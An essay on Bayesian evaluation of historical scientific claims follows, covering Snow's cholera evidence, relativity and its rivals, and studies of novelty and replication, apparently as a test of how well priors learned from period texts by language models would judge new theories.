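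The predisposing cause was an auxiliary assumption in Duhem's sense, and it made Snow's table much weaker evidence against miasma theory. Suppose that miasma theory with this assumption allowed dirty water to multiply the death rate by any factor from 1 to 20, and that Snow's theory allowed any factor from 5 to 20, with every factor in each range equally probable. The observed factor was about 8.5. Its density is 1/15 under Snow's theory and 1/19 under the modified miasma theory, so the Bayes factor is 1.27, or about a third of a bit. These ranges are invented, but any similar ones would give a similar result. The table provides 532 bits of evidence against equal risk but almost none for choosing between Snow and the committee. If Snow's theory started with a penalty of ten bits, it would need about 30 such studies to reach even odds.

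Other observations could have separated the two theories much better. A widow in Hampstead who had Broad Street water brought to her died of cholera when there were no other cases in the neighbourhood. Suppose one Hampstead resident in a thousand drank water from that pump. If the water had nothing to do with cholera, the chance that the only person to die there would be one of those drinkers is about one in a thousand, whereas under Snow's theory it is very likely. A single death could therefore supply nearly ten bits of evidence for his theory. Paneth and colleagues point out that Snow got this information from a doctor on the Board's own team of inspectors, but the committee's report doesn't discuss such revealing exceptions.

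Brewery workers near the pump were another exception and escaped the outbreak. Snow found that they had their own water supply. If they had been drinking from the pump, their good health would have been a serious problem for his theory. Paneth and colleagues argue that the committee's theory, by contrast, was so general that almost nothing could contradict it.

In Bayesian terms, a theory that can accommodate many outcomes has to divide its probability among them, because the probabilities of all possible outcomes add up to one. If the brewery workers have a 90% chance of escaping under miasma theory, the chance that some of them die can be only 10%. But a writer who explains events after they happen doesn't have to divide probability this way, and could attribute the workers' escape to strong constitutions or their deaths, had they died, to the smells in the street.

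Snow also argued against the view that the water only predisposed people to a cause in the air. He had found maidservants and young men who died within days of coming from the country to houses that Southwark and Vauxhall supplied, which left little time for the water to weaken them. When a single well became contaminated, nearly everyone who drank from it fell ill together, while cholera did not increase among the people around them. If the water only weakened people, it was hard to see why the cause in the air would strike all the well's drinkers at once.

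But Snow also had to explain away evidence against his theory. A dispenser in Newcastle had accidentally drunk some of a cholera patient's evacuations and stayed well. Snow suggested that the dose might have been too large to cause the disease, just as a whole sack of seed planted in one hole may not produce a crop. This was pure speculation, and a critic could fairly have compared it with the predisposing cause.

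### Seeing the microbe and proving its role

The committee's scientists probably saw the organism that causes cholera. The microscopist Arthur Hill Hassall found tiny moving organisms, which he called vibriones, in "every drop of every sample" of the patients' watery stools, but very few in the stools of healthy people. He considered whether the vibriones caused the disease but decided instead that a sick gut gave them ideal conditions to multiply. The Italian microscopist Filippo Pacini saw similar organisms during the Florence epidemic of 1854 and concluded that they were the cause.

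Both men had much the same evidence. Patients should be full of the organisms whether the organisms cause cholera or merely thrive in people who have it, so the Bayes factor is close to 1. In an earlier paper on Snow, *A case study in explanatory power* (2011), Tulodziecki argues that nobody could settle what caused cholera without observing its bacterium. Hassall's example suggests that observing it wasn't enough to settle the question.

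In the late 1850s and 1860s, the French chemist Louis Pasteur showed that living microorganisms cause fermentation. Farr had based his account of disease on the work of the chemist Justus Liebig, who thought fermentation was purely chemical and denied that yeast was alive. If ferments were living things, a doctor could keep much of Farr's theory and still believe in germs.

In 1876 Robert Koch reported growing the anthrax bacterium outside the body and giving healthy animals anthrax with it. This was evidence that the bacteria caused the disease, because bacteria that merely thrived in animals that were already sick should not have harmed healthy ones. An existing language model trained on historical London texts has an 1875 cutoff, just before this result.

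Koch identified the cholera bacterium in 1883 and 1884, but he couldn't convincingly reproduce the disease in animals. The Munich hygienist Max von Pettenkofer, who thought the bacterium was harmless without the right local conditions, drank a culture of it in 1892 and had only mild symptoms. Like the Newcastle dispenser's accident, this counted against the unqualified claim that swallowing the germ causes cholera, but much less against the claim that it sometimes does. According to *Death and miasma in Victorian London*, some people continued to believe in miasma into the twentieth century.

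### A model with the period's likelihoods

The literature of 1855 was divided on the Broad Street pump. The local parish's inquiry supported Snow, finding that the cesspool of a house where a baby had died of cholera lay inches from the pump's decayed lining. But the Board published far more than Snow did. Its 1855 reports on the epidemic came to 273 pages, plus a 352-page scientific appendix, while Snow's book had 137 pages before its appendix. Much of the Board's text recorded wind, cloud, air pressure and other weather, because its theory implied that these mattered.

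Correcting the prior for this imbalance would not be enough. Suppose someone gave an 1855 model even prior odds and used it to estimate the probability of the figures in Snow's table under each theory. If the model had learned to treat impure water as a predisposing cause, it might assign the figures a high probability under both. It would then update by a third of a bit, as in the calculation above, and the other 500 or so bits would not count towards Snow's theory. It might also have learned that a district's height and the wind direction were important, and given them more weight than the death of a widow in Hampstead.

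The Predictor proposed by Bengio and colleagues would treat the committee's conclusion only as something the committee wrote. But it would still need causal models to calculate how probable Snow's counts are under each theory, and if it took those models from the medical literature, they would include the predisposing cause.

Part of the problem is easy to check for. An experimenter could prompt the model for the probability that the brewery workers escape, given miasma theory, and separately for the probability that some of them die. If both come out at 0.9, the model has learned the period's habit of explaining events afterwards. Rescaling them to add up to one gives 0.5 each. If the workers' escape has a probability of 0.9 under Snow's theory, observing it then provides 0.85 bits of evidence for his theory instead of none.

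The model could also do better than the committee by working out likelihoods from other facts in its training data. For example, it could estimate how many people in Hampstead drank Broad Street water without knowing anything about bacteria. Hassall's vibriones would still have been ambiguous evidence, because both theories predicted large numbers of them in cholera patients.

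## Relativity in the physics literature before 1905 and before 1915

By 1930 continental drift already had advocates in print, as did the theory of waterborne cholera by 1855, so a model trained on the literature of those years would only have had to rank these theories. Albert Einstein published special relativity in September 1905 and the final equations of general relativity in November 1915. A model with a cutoff before either date would have had to propose the corresponding theory from the existing physics literature.

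### In print by the end of 1904

Newton's laws of motion are the same for every steadily moving observer. Einstein (1907), in *On the Relativity Principle and the Conclusions Drawn from It*, begins by noting that they keep their form when one replaces a position x with x − vt, where v is the observer's speed. James Clerk Maxwell's equations for electricity and magnetism don't keep their form under this change. They give light a single speed, c, which nineteenth-century physicists took to be its speed through the ether, a medium they thought filled all space. Optical experiments should then have been able to detect the Earth's motion through it.

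The Earth orbits the Sun at about a ten-thousandth of the speed of light. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for an effect of the order of the square of this ratio, one part in a hundred million, by comparing light travelling along two perpendicular paths. They found nothing of the expected size. George FitzGerald and the Dutch physicist Hendrik Lorentz each suggested that bodies moving through the ether shrink slightly in the direction of motion, just enough to hide the effect. By 1904 Lorentz had a much more general treatment, which used new variables for position and time in a moving system. In modern notation they are

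x′ = (x − vt)/√(1 − v²/c²)

t′ = (t − vx/c²)/√(1 − v²/c²)

Maxwell's equations for empty space keep their form in these variables. Einstein's 1905 paper contains the same transformation, but Lorentz considered t′ a mathematical aid, not the time on a moving clock.

The French mathematician Henri Poincaré had supplied much of the physical interpretation. In 1898 he argued that people have no direct intuition of whether two distant events are simultaneous, so they need a rule for deciding. In 1900 he described moving observers who set their clocks by exchanging light signals and showed that these clocks would read Lorentz's t′, at least approximately. In a 1904 lecture he listed a "principle of relativity" among the general principles of physics.

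The training data of a model with a cutoff at the end of 1904 could therefore include the equations, the principle and the rule for setting clocks. The model would still have had to treat the principle of relativity and the constant speed of light as starting points, derive the equations from them, and drop the ether. Lorentz and Poincaré knew this material better than anyone, and neither took that step, even though it looks short today. The training data of a model such as GPT-1900, with a cutoff around 1900, would not include Lorentz's 1904 paper.

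### Why no measurement could separate Lorentz from Einstein

If two observers pass each other at 60% of the speed of light, each finds that the other's clock advances only 48 minutes in an hour. In Einstein's theory, the two descriptions are equally valid. In Lorentz's theory, an observer at rest in the ether is right that the other's clock is slow. The moving observer gets the same result only because motion has slowed their own clocks and put them out of step with one another. Nobody can find out which observer is at rest, because motion through the ether affects every instrument by exactly the amount needed to cancel any sign of the motion.

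Lorentz had to assume more than Einstein to reach the same predictions. *The origin of the spacetime metric* notes that their predictions coincided partly because Lorentz assumed that electrons change shape when they move. The agreement wasn't quite complete in 1904. Frederick Trouton had tried to detect the Earth's motion with an electrical condenser hung in a torsion balance. Lorentz's theory predicted a tiny effect, too small for Trouton's apparatus to detect, whereas relativity predicts none. Lorentz later removed the discrepancy by adopting the relativistic relation between energy and mass. *The classical ether-drift experiments* (2013) quotes a December 1912 lecture in Leiden in which the physicist Paul Ehrenfest said there was no "experimentum crucis", or deciding experiment, between the two theories.

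The Bayes factor between them was therefore 1, so any preference for one over the other had to come from the prior. According to *Similarities between the speed limit in relativity and the sound barrier* (2026), the arguments for Einstein's version have always concerned economy and explanatory power, not experiment. Poincaré still described light as vibrations of the ether in 1912, and Lorentz believed in the ether until his death in 1928.

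A text-trained prior from 1905 would probably have heavily favoured Lorentz's theory over Einstein's. Almost everything physicists had written about light for decades mentioned or assumed the ether, and nearly all writing of any kind assumed that two distant events either happen at the same time or don't. The texts of the next few years would have caused a different problem. Weinstein (2012) writes in *Variation of Mass with Velocity* that scientists at a 1906 meeting in Stuttgart didn't yet distinguish Lorentz's theory from Einstein's. If a model learned the two theories as a single "Lorentz–Einstein theory", its probability for Einstein's theory would partly be a probability for Lorentz's.

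Jimenez, Peña Garay and colleagues (2026), in *The Coherence Principle*, propose a prior for cases like this. They list the confirmed rules of a successful background theory, such as symmetries and conservation laws, and count how many a new model breaks without independent motivation. In the simplest version, each violation multiplies the model's prior by 1/e (about 0.37), a penalty of about 1.4 bits. With the paper's list of rules, the prior favors special relativity over Lorentz's ether by about 2.7 to 1, a difference of one violation.

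That result depends on who lists the confirmed rules. A physicist in 1905 might well have included absolute time and the existence of the ether. Special relativity would then have had two violations and Lorentz's theory one, making the odds 2.7 to 1 against Einstein. According to the paper, the method picks the historical winner when the rules come from the correct domain and time, but the correct domain is much easier to identify afterwards. Still, a penalty of one or two bits is small, and a prior with explicit reasons is easier to dispute than one hidden in a model's training data.

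A better argument for Einstein is that special relativity explains what Janssen (2002), in *Reconsidering a Scientific Revolution*, calls an unexplained coincidence in Lorentz's theory. The laws of electromagnetic fields and the laws governing matter both keep their form under Lorentz's transformation, but his theory doesn't explain why such different laws share this property. In special relativity, the structure of space and time is the common cause.

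As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a version of Lorentz's theory leaves open whether the forces inside matter obey the transformation, and gives each of three different experiments a one-in-four chance of failing to detect the ether. If all three fail, as special relativity predicts, the results give six bits of evidence for special relativity over this version of Lorentz's theory. Lorentz could bring the Bayes factor back to 1 by assuming that every force obeys the transformation. As with Vulcan, a brevity prior would penalize the extra assumption, but a text-trained prior might not.

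Preferring Lorentz's theory would not have put a model at a disadvantage in 1905, but it could have been a serious disadvantage by 1911. Einstein reached general relativity by starting from his 1905 treatment of space and time, and it is hard to see how anyone would have found the theory by starting from a fixed ether and absolute time.

### Kaufmann's electrons

Some measurements did seem to count against both theories. Since 1901 Walter Kaufmann had been studying electrons from radium that moved at up to about 90% of the speed of light. He sent them through parallel electric and magnetic fields, which deflected them in perpendicular directions so that they traced a curve on a photographic plate. The curve's shape showed how an electron's resistance to sideways deflection, then called its transverse mass, increased with speed.

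Max Abraham had calculated the increase for an electron that stays a rigid sphere, and Alfred Bucherer for one that flattens but keeps its volume. Lorentz's electron contracts only in the direction of motion, and Einstein got the same formula as Lorentz without assuming anything about the electron's shape. The formulas, which Weinstein reproduces, give these masses as multiples of the electron's mass at rest:

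| Speed (fraction of c) | Abraham | Bucherer | Lorentz and Einstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.12 | 1.10 | 1.15 |
| 0.8 | 1.47 | 1.41 | 1.67 |
| 0.9 | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.29 |

In 1905 Kaufmann concluded that his latest results counted against Lorentz's hypothesis and therefore against Einstein's too. He added that if the results refuted the hypothesis, the attempt to base all of physics on the principle of relative motion had failed. He reached the same conclusion in his full paper of 1906. Abraham's and Bucherer's formulas both fitted his data reasonably well.

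Lorentz took this badly, and in March 1906 he wrote to Poincaré that he was at the end of his Latin, meaning he had no idea what to do next. Max Planck recalculated nine of Kaufmann's data points and, according to Weinstein, found nothing seriously wrong with the analysis. But Planck pointed out in Stuttgart that neither theory fitted the data properly, and he didn't think one theory's smaller deviations were enough to choose between them. Kaufmann agreed that neither fitted, but replied that the deviations from Lorentz's theory were far too large to be errors of observation.

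In his 1907 review, Einstein accepted that the deviations were systematic and larger than Kaufmann's estimated errors, and that Abraham's and Bucherer's curves came closer to the data. He thought that only more varied observations could show whether the cause was an unrecognized error or a fault in relativity. He also thought the rival theories rather improbable, because no broader theory suggested their assumptions about the shape of a moving electron.

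This is an argument from a prior, and it is reasonable because a single fault could have affected all of Kaufmann's measurements. If there was a 10% chance that a fault in the apparatus had produced the curve, his data could provide at most 3.3 bits of evidence against relativity, a factor of about 10. Somebody who started with odds of 20 to 1 in favour of relativity over Abraham's theory would still have favoured it by at least about 2 to 1.

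A model trained on the literature up to the end of 1906 would probably have given relativity a low starting probability. Abraham's theory was part of an ambitious and popular programme to derive mechanics from electromagnetism, while Planck wrote to Einstein in July 1907 that supporters of relativity were still "such a modest group". The best published data also favoured Abraham's theory. The low probability would have been wrong, but a careful judge at the time might well have agreed with it.

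In 1908 Bucherer used crossed electric and magnetic fields to select electrons of a single speed. His results fitted the Lorentz–Einstein formula and contradicted both Abraham's formula and his own. Bucherer (1908) wrote to Einstein that he had trusted Kaufmann's measurements when he began and was astonished by the result. Adolf Bestelmeyer criticized the new experiment at once, and physicists didn't generally accept any data on the question until about 1915. In 1938 C. T. Zahn and A. H. Spees argued that even Bucherer's kind of experiment could not have distinguished the theories. If they were right, many physicists had accepted the correct formula partly because of measurements too weak to establish it. By 1938 other evidence supported relativity, including fine details of the light hydrogen emits.

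### What a 1911 corpus held

General relativity would have been much harder to propose, but a model with a 1911 cutoff, as in Hassabis's test, would have had a surprising amount of help. Einstein had already published his first step, the equivalence principle, in a 1907 review. According to this principle, nobody can distinguish the effects of gravity from those of acceleration in a small enough region. For example, a person in a windowless box sees dropped objects fall the same way whether the box is standing on the Earth or accelerating through empty space. Einstein concluded that gravity bends light and affects the rate of clocks.

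In 1911 Einstein calculated that a ray of light passing close to the Sun should bend by 0.83 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree), and he asked astronomers to check this during an eclipse. The final theory gives about twice as much, because space is curved as well as time. His 1911 paper appeared in the autumn, so training data "up to 1911" would include it only if the cutoff were at the end of that year. A model trained on the paper would have learned a promising line of research, but also an incorrect value for the bending.

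Hermann Minkowski had given special relativity a geometrical form in 1908. Observers in relative motion disagree about the time t and the distances x, y and z between two events, but they all agree on

s² = c²t² − x² − y² − z²

General relativity replaces this fixed formula with one that can vary from place to place. The mathematics for this was also in print. Bernhard Riemann had described curved spaces with any number of dimensions, and in 1901 Gregorio Ricci and Tullio Levi-Civita published a systematic calculus for them. Einstein didn't know this work until Marcel Grossmann told him about it in 1912, so before then a model trained on both physics and mathematics would have had an advantage over him.

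Finally, Mercury's orbit turned by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory could account for. By 1911 few astronomers still attributed the discrepancy to the hypothetical planet Vulcan, but many found it acceptable to attribute it to dust near the Sun, as Hugo von Seeliger had in 1906. The anomaly was well known, but most of those who wrote about it didn't see it as a reason to replace Newton's theory.

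Nobody had published the idea that gravity is the curvature of spacetime, or any equations for it. The literature also supported other approaches. Newton's gravity acts instantly at any distance, which special relativity rules out, so several physicists were looking for a replacement. Abraham published one in 1912. Gunnar Nordström's theory of 1913 was a less drastic change than Einstein's and agreed with Newton's in ordinary circumstances, though it got Mercury's orbit wrong. A model that stayed close to the literature of 1911 might well have produced something like Nordström's theory, and many physicists would have considered that an excellent answer.

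An English-only corpus would have been much less useful. Einstein's 1905 paper did not appear in English until 1920, as *The Electrodynamics of Moving Bodies*. The equivalence principle first appeared in German in *Über das Relativitätsprinzip und die aus demselben gezogenen Folgerungen*, whose English translations date from 1977 and 1987. Ricci and Levi-Civita published their calculus in French. But Lorentz's 1904 paper came out in English, as did the report of the Michelson–Morley experiment and much British work on the ether. Although English-language journals discussed relativity by 1911, a model trained only on English would have learned Einstein's case mostly from other people, while having Lorentz's in his own words, and it might have had to work out the equivalence principle itself.

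### Were the axioms the bottleneck?

Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, uses general relativity as a case study of whether a language model could make such a discovery. He starts from a diagram that Einstein drew in a letter, in which the scientist leaps from experience to axioms, deduces consequences from them, and checks these consequences against experience. Zahavy argues that language models are good at induction (finding patterns in data) and increasingly good at deduction, but that neither induction nor deduction can produce the axioms.

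The case against induction is that there was hardly any data to find a pattern in. Newton's theory was extremely accurate, and astronomers had explained the only known anomaly, in Mercury's orbit, by proposing an unseen planet, Vulcan. A system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have had almost no error to reduce. Zahavy suggests that a system looking for a shorter description of the data might have added a planet instead of adopting an unfamiliar geometry. *Einstein's Speed*, a post on a discussion forum, also says that Einstein had almost no experimental data for general relativity.

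Zahavy is more optimistic about deduction. Zahavy lists seven requirements that Einstein wanted his theory to meet, including the equivalence principle and agreement with Newton's theory for weak gravity, and argues that a modern model given Einstein's assumptions could plausibly derive the rest. The remaining step is abduction, which means inventing a hypothesis to explain something puzzling. According to Zahavy, Einstein did this by imagining what a falling person would feel. Zahavy considers language models "structurally incapable" of abduction and suggests that AI would need simulated worlds to act in.

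The claim that data were scarce is only partly right. Zahavy mentions that physicists had checked the equality of inertial mass (how strongly an object resists acceleration) and gravitational mass (how strongly gravity pulls on it) to one part in a billion, and treats this as a success for Newton's theory. But Newton's theory doesn't explain the equality, while the equivalence principle requires it. Newton himself had checked it to about one part in a thousand. If a physicist had considered every difference within that range equally probable, narrowing the range a millionfold would supply about 20 bits of evidence for any theory in which the two masses must be exactly equal. A text-trained model would probably have missed the significance of this familiar result, as most physicists did, because textbooks stated the equality as a fact that needed no explanation.

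These 20 bits favour Nordström's theory as much as general relativity, so Zahavy is right that the data alone could not have led anyone to Einstein's equations. Physicists wanted a new theory partly because Newton's instantaneous gravity conflicted with special relativity. Zahavy accepts that an AI could find such a contradiction in the literature, but points out that finding it doesn't show how to resolve it.

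How much of the difficulty lay in finding the axioms depends on the cutoff date. Zahavy asks how Einstein came up with the equivalence principle, which by 1911 had been in print for four years. By then, physicists had published at least four of the seven requirements in some form: the equivalence principle, the hope of extending relativity to accelerated observers, a general mathematical description of energy and stress, and agreement with Newton. A 1906 cutoff would be a much better test of the step Zahavy asks about.

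The history also suggests that finding the axioms was only part of the difficulty. By 1913 Einstein and Grossmann had settled on the main requirements and found almost the right mathematical object. They rejected it because they wrongly believed that it didn't reduce to Newton's theory for weak gravity, an error Zahavy traces to an assumption about what a static gravitational field looks like. Correcting this and several later mistakes took until November 1915. A system that could check derivations quickly might have saved them two years without any leap of imagination.

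Zahavy reports no experiment, and the claim that language models can't make the leap rests largely on Einstein's descriptions of his thinking, in which he said words seemed to play no role. This is good evidence about Einstein, but it doesn't show that nobody could reach the same principle through words, and he had no trouble explaining the falling observer in words afterwards. *How are scientific concepts birthed?* (2026) takes the opposite approach and tries to write formal rules for how physicists form new concepts, also using Einstein as its case study. If such rules exist, a program could follow them without imagining a fall. But it is easier to find rules that lead to a known theory than rules that would have produced it in 1907.

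### After 1915

Once Einstein had his equations, evidence for them came quickly. They implied that Mercury's orbit turns by an extra 0.1035 arcseconds on each trip around the Sun. Mercury makes about 415 trips a century, so the extra turning adds up to 43 arcseconds a century. This matched observation, and Einstein had no adjustable number he could have used to force the match.

Astronomers used the eclipse of May 1919 to measure how much the Sun bends starlight. General relativity predicted 1.75 arcseconds at the Sun's edge, and a Newtonian calculation that treats light as falling particles gave 0.87. Arthur Eddington's team on the island of Príncipe measured 1.61, with a probable error of 0.30. A small telescope at Sobral in Brazil gave 1.98, with a probable error of 0.12. If these errors are accurate, Príncipe provides about two bits of evidence for Einstein and Sobral provides 27. But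 another telescope at Sobral gave a value close to Newton's, which the astronomers discounted because the images were out of focus. A 1% chance of a similar fault in the small telescope's result would limit its evidence to 6.6 bits. Adding the two bits from Príncipe and the 4.9 bits that Jefferys and Berger calculated for Mercury is enough to raise a prior of about one in 10,000 to even odds.

The astronomers announced the eclipse results in London on 6 November 1919, and newspapers made Einstein famous within days. Some physicists still offered rival explanations or objected to the theory's abstract mathematics, and some of the hostility was antisemitic. When Einstein received the 1921 Nobel Prize in Physics, the citation mentioned the photoelectric effect but not relativity. A model's training data from the 1920s would have included plenty of text on both sides.

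But general relativity passed a dramatic test within four years of its publication. Continental drift and waterborne cholera were easy to state, yet decades passed before there was evidence for them that their critics couldn't explain away. Astronomers had known some of the best evidence for general relativity, the anomaly in Mercury's orbit, since 1859, but it could hardly count in favour of curved spacetime until somebody proposed the idea.

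A physicist could have a strong prior against Einstein's view of space and time and still accept the evidence. Lorentz still believed in the ether, but he had followed the development of general relativity closely and worked on it himself. In September 1919 he telegraphed Einstein the first news that Eddington had found the bending of starlight.

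## How often surprising claims turn out right

Continental drift, germ theory and relativity are famous because they turned out to be right. Most unorthodox proposals turn out to be wrong and people soon forget them, so a list of famous ones consists mostly of successes. A prior that gave every unorthodox proposal a low probability would score badly on such a list, even if hundreds of proposals missing from the list had turned out to be wrong. This problem, hindsight selection, arises whenever someone chooses test cases by their outcomes.

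### Scoring every claim

A fairer test would score the prior on all the unorthodox claims of a period, including the forgotten ones. One way is to use the logarithmic score. If a prior gives a claim probability p, the score is log2(1/p) bits if the claim turns out true and log2(1/(1−p)) bits if it turns out false. A lower total across all the claims is better. A forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probabilities they believe, so exaggerating in either direction doesn't help.

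Suppose a period produced 1,000 unorthodox claims and five of them were true. One prior gives each claim a probability of 0.5%, and another gives each 10%:

| | Prior of 0.5% | Prior of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Five true claims | 38 bits | 17 bits |
| 995 false claims | 7 bits | 151 bits |
| Total | 45 bits | 168 bits |

The sceptical prior does much better overall than the 10% prior, though it does worse on the five true claims, which are the only ones a historian is likely to check. The harm to those claims is small. Each needs 4.5 more bits of evidence to reach even odds, which two more fossils of the kind in the continental drift example would provide.

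The 10% prior still produces probabilities that are too high after the evidence comes in. Suppose researchers test 1,000 claims, five of them true, with an experiment that gives the wrong answer 5% of the time. About five true claims and 50 false ones will pass. Someone with a prior of 0.5% would then give each of these claims a probability of 9%, which is about right, while someone with a prior of 10% would give each 68%. A guardrail with the 10% prior would block many harmless actions, since almost any action is dangerous according to some fringe theory.

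An extremely low prior can also score well. A prior that gives every claim one chance in a billion totals 150 bits, which is still better than the 10% prior, but a true theory would then need 30 bits of evidence to reach even odds. An experimenter should therefore also score the posterior.

Each of these priors gives every unorthodox claim the same probability. Suppose a prior instead gave 10% to each of 50 claims, including all five true ones, and 0.01% to each of the other 950. Its total would be 24 bits, about half that of the best prior in the table. So whether a 1925 model would have ranked continental drift above the other unorthodox claims of 1925 matters more than whether it would have given drift a low probability.

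The figure of five in 1,000 is invented, and the result depends on it. If 100 of the claims were true, the 10% prior would have the better score, 469 bits against 771. Nobody knows the real proportion for any period, partly because failed claims are hard to find and partly because a single theory, such as Wegener's, can contain both true and false claims.

### N-rays, polywater and cold fusion

In 1903 the French physicist René Blondlot announced a new kind of radiation, N-rays, which he detected by a slight brightening of a faint light. Dozens of other scientists reported seeing the effect. In 1904 the American physicist Robert Wood visited Blondlot's laboratory and secretly removed a prism that the experiment needed, but the reported readings stayed the same.

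The observers who reported N-rays all judged tiny changes in brightness by eye, so they could all have made the same mistake. If there was a 10% chance of such a mistake, all their reports together could multiply the odds in favour of N-rays by at most ten. That would raise a prior of 0.5% to about 5%, and a prior of 10% to just over 50%.

In the 1960s a Soviet group led by the chemist Boris Deryagin described a thick form of water, later called polywater, that appeared in very narrow tubes and had unusual freezing and boiling points. Other laboratories confirmed the strange properties, which turned out to come from impurities. In 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced that they had produced nuclear fusion at room temperature in a simple electrical cell. Their main evidence was unexplained heat. Most laboratories that tried to reproduce it failed, and enough fusion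 to produce that heat should have released enough neutrons to endanger anyone in the room.

A low prior would have worked well for all three episodes, but a prior learned from text might not have been low. N-rays and polywater each led to a burst of papers, many of them favourable, and a model whose training data ended at the height of the excitement would have learned from those papers. N-rays also fitted the literature of 1903 rather well, because physicists had recently discovered X-rays and radioactivity.

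X-rays themselves were at least as surprising when Wilhelm Röntgen announced them in 1895. But anyone with the right equipment could use them to photograph the bones in a hand, and physicists accepted them within weeks. A low prior did little harm in this case because the evidence was strong and easy to reproduce.

### Do surprising findings replicate less often?

In 2015 a large group of psychologists reported on repeating 100 studies from three psychology journals. They used the original materials and asked the original researchers to review their plans. Of the 97 studies that had reported a positive result, 35 produced a statistically significant effect in the same direction when repeated. If all the original effects had been real and as large as reported, about 89 should have done so.

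More surprising results were less likely to replicate, with a rank correlation of −0.24. If the studies had split evenly into a surprising half and an unsurprising half, a correlation of that size would mean that about 24% of the surprising findings replicated, compared with about 48% of the others. That is a difference of 1.5 bits in log odds.

The strength of the original evidence seems to have mattered somewhat more. The original P value (the probability of a result at least as extreme if there were no real effect) correlated at −0.33 with successful replication. Of the original results with a P value below 0.001, 63% replicated, compared with two of the eleven above 0.04. Half of the findings in cognitive psychology replicated, but only a quarter of those in social psychology did. If findings in social psychology also tended to be more surprising, some of the apparent effect of surprise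 may be due to a difference between the two fields.

These results support only a modest penalty on surprising findings. They also concern single experimental effects from one discipline, which are very different from theories about the Earth's crust or gravity. And a replication tests whether a result is reliable, not whether its explanation is right. For example, Farr's law relating elevation to cholera deaths also held in Liverpool, even though the miasma theory used to explain it was false.

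### Novel papers and their citations

Studies of how influential novel work becomes are much larger than studies of whether it is true. *Bias against Novelty in Science* (Wang, Veugelers and Stephan, 2017) measured a paper's novelty by which journals it cites together. A pair of journals counted as new if no earlier paper since 1980 had cited both. Each new pair got a difficulty score between 0 and 1, with higher scores for journals that had less in common.

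The score compares how often each journal is cited alongside other journals. Suppose papers cite journal A together with three other journals 3, 0 and 5 times, and journal B together with the same three 6, 2 and 3 times. The cosine similarity of these patterns (1 for identical patterns) is 0.81, so the difficulty of combining A and B is only 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. A paper's novelty is the sum of the scores for all its new journal pairs.

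One of their examples is a 2001 paper on valproic acid, a drug for epilepsy and bipolar disorder. It showed that the drug blocks an enzyme involved in switching genes on and off, which led to many studies of the drug as a cancer treatment. The paper cited 42 journals, which make 861 pairs, nine of them new.

Wang and colleagues applied the measure to 1,056,936 articles published in 2001. Highly novel papers were more likely than others to end up among the 1% most cited, but their citation counts also varied more, and they were more likely to have very little impact. According to VoxEU's *Bias against novelty science*, novel papers were less likely to be top cited within the first five years, and they had a significantly higher chance only after at least nine years. This recognition came mostly from other disciplines, and novel papers were not significantly more likely to be highly cited in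 their own.

If a model's training data ended two or three years after such a paper, the later publications in it would therefore show little sign of the paper's importance. The delay might be worse if the data came mainly from the paper's own field, much as a corpus of American geology would have left out most of the interest in continental drift. Novel ideas can also be hard to fund. Wang and colleagues cite a field experiment at an American medical school in which evaluators systematically gave lower scores to highly novel proposals.

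*Science and Technology Advance through Surprise* (Shi and Evans, 2019) used data from tens of millions of papers, patents and researchers to estimate how probable each combination of ideas was, rather than asking whether a pair of journals was new. Its models predicted more than 95% of the next year's combinations, but they only had to tell real combinations from random ones, many of which make no sense, so this is less impressive than it sounds. More relevantly, a combination's improbability predicted up to half of the likelihood that it would attract outsized citations and major awards.

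The published version, *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact* (2023), describes the model as a hypergraph, a network in which one link can join any number of items. The model can therefore treat all of a paper's keywords as a single combination. For example, three keywords might be common, both individually and in pairs, even though no one has used all three together.

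Most of the breakthroughs in the 2019 analysis occurred when researchers from a distant field unexpectedly solved a problem. *Science and Technology Advance through Surprise* calls this an expedition and measures it by the distance between a team's background and the audience of the journal where the team publishes. Wegener, who worked mainly as a meteorologist, made such an expedition into geology, and the chemist Pasteur made one into medicine. Many cranks have also ventured into distant fields, but they rarely get into the journals that such studies cover.

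*Atypical combinations and scientific impact*, an analysis of 17.9 million papers, found that the highest-impact work consists mostly of very conventional combinations with a few unusual ones added. Papers with this mixture were twice as likely to be highly cited. *Beyond Single-Dimension Novelty* (2026) mentions a similar view, that impact is greatest at moderate levels of novelty. Wegener also used ordinary geological evidence to support one very unusual claim, continental drift, so a model might have predicted most of his book quite well.

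### What happens when a leading scientist dies

Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth triumphs because its opponents eventually die. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) tested a version of this claim in the life sciences. They identified 452 eminent scientists who died while still active, and compared 3,076 narrow fields they had worked in with 31,142 similar fields whose eminent scientists were still alive.

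After a star's death, papers by the star's former collaborators fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison fields, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. The rise was largest, at about 38%, among the 1% most cited papers, and there was none in the least cited quarter. The additional papers came mostly from people outside the field, who tended not to build on the star's work.

The stars don't seem to have kept these people out deliberately. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 served on National Institutes of Health panels that judge grant applications, and only three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that outsiders didn't want to challenge a famous scientist. They also found that the new work didn't radically disrupt the fields or necessarily contradict what researchers already believed, so the deaths were not followed by revolutions like continental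 drift, even small ones.

If outsiders hold back while a star is alive, their ideas hardly appear in the literature, so a prior learned from it has few of their arguments to draw on. Reducing the weight of the star's own papers wouldn't help, because nobody wrote the missing ones. The effect may differ in other sciences. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to fields with a different structure, and note that studies of paradigm shifts have found little evidence that established scientists accept new ideas more slowly than novices.

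### Measuring surprise with a language model

Zhang and Evans come closest to testing a text-trained prior directly in *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact* (2025). They calculated the perplexity of the abstracts of more than two million papers that appeared after the training cutoffs of five open language models. Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the average surprisal per token in bits, so a perplexity of 8 means an average of three bits per token, as if the model were choosing among eight equally likely tokens each time.

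These are the averages for one of the models, Llama-3-8B, with the bits calculated from the average perplexity:

| Group of papers | Average perplexity | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| Review articles | 8.97 | 3.17 |
| Papers that experts named as unsurprising | 9.14 | 3.19 |
| Original research articles | 9.15 | 3.19 |
| *Physics World*'s top ten breakthroughs of 2024 | 11.02 | 3.46 |
| Retracted research articles | 12.09 | 3.60 |
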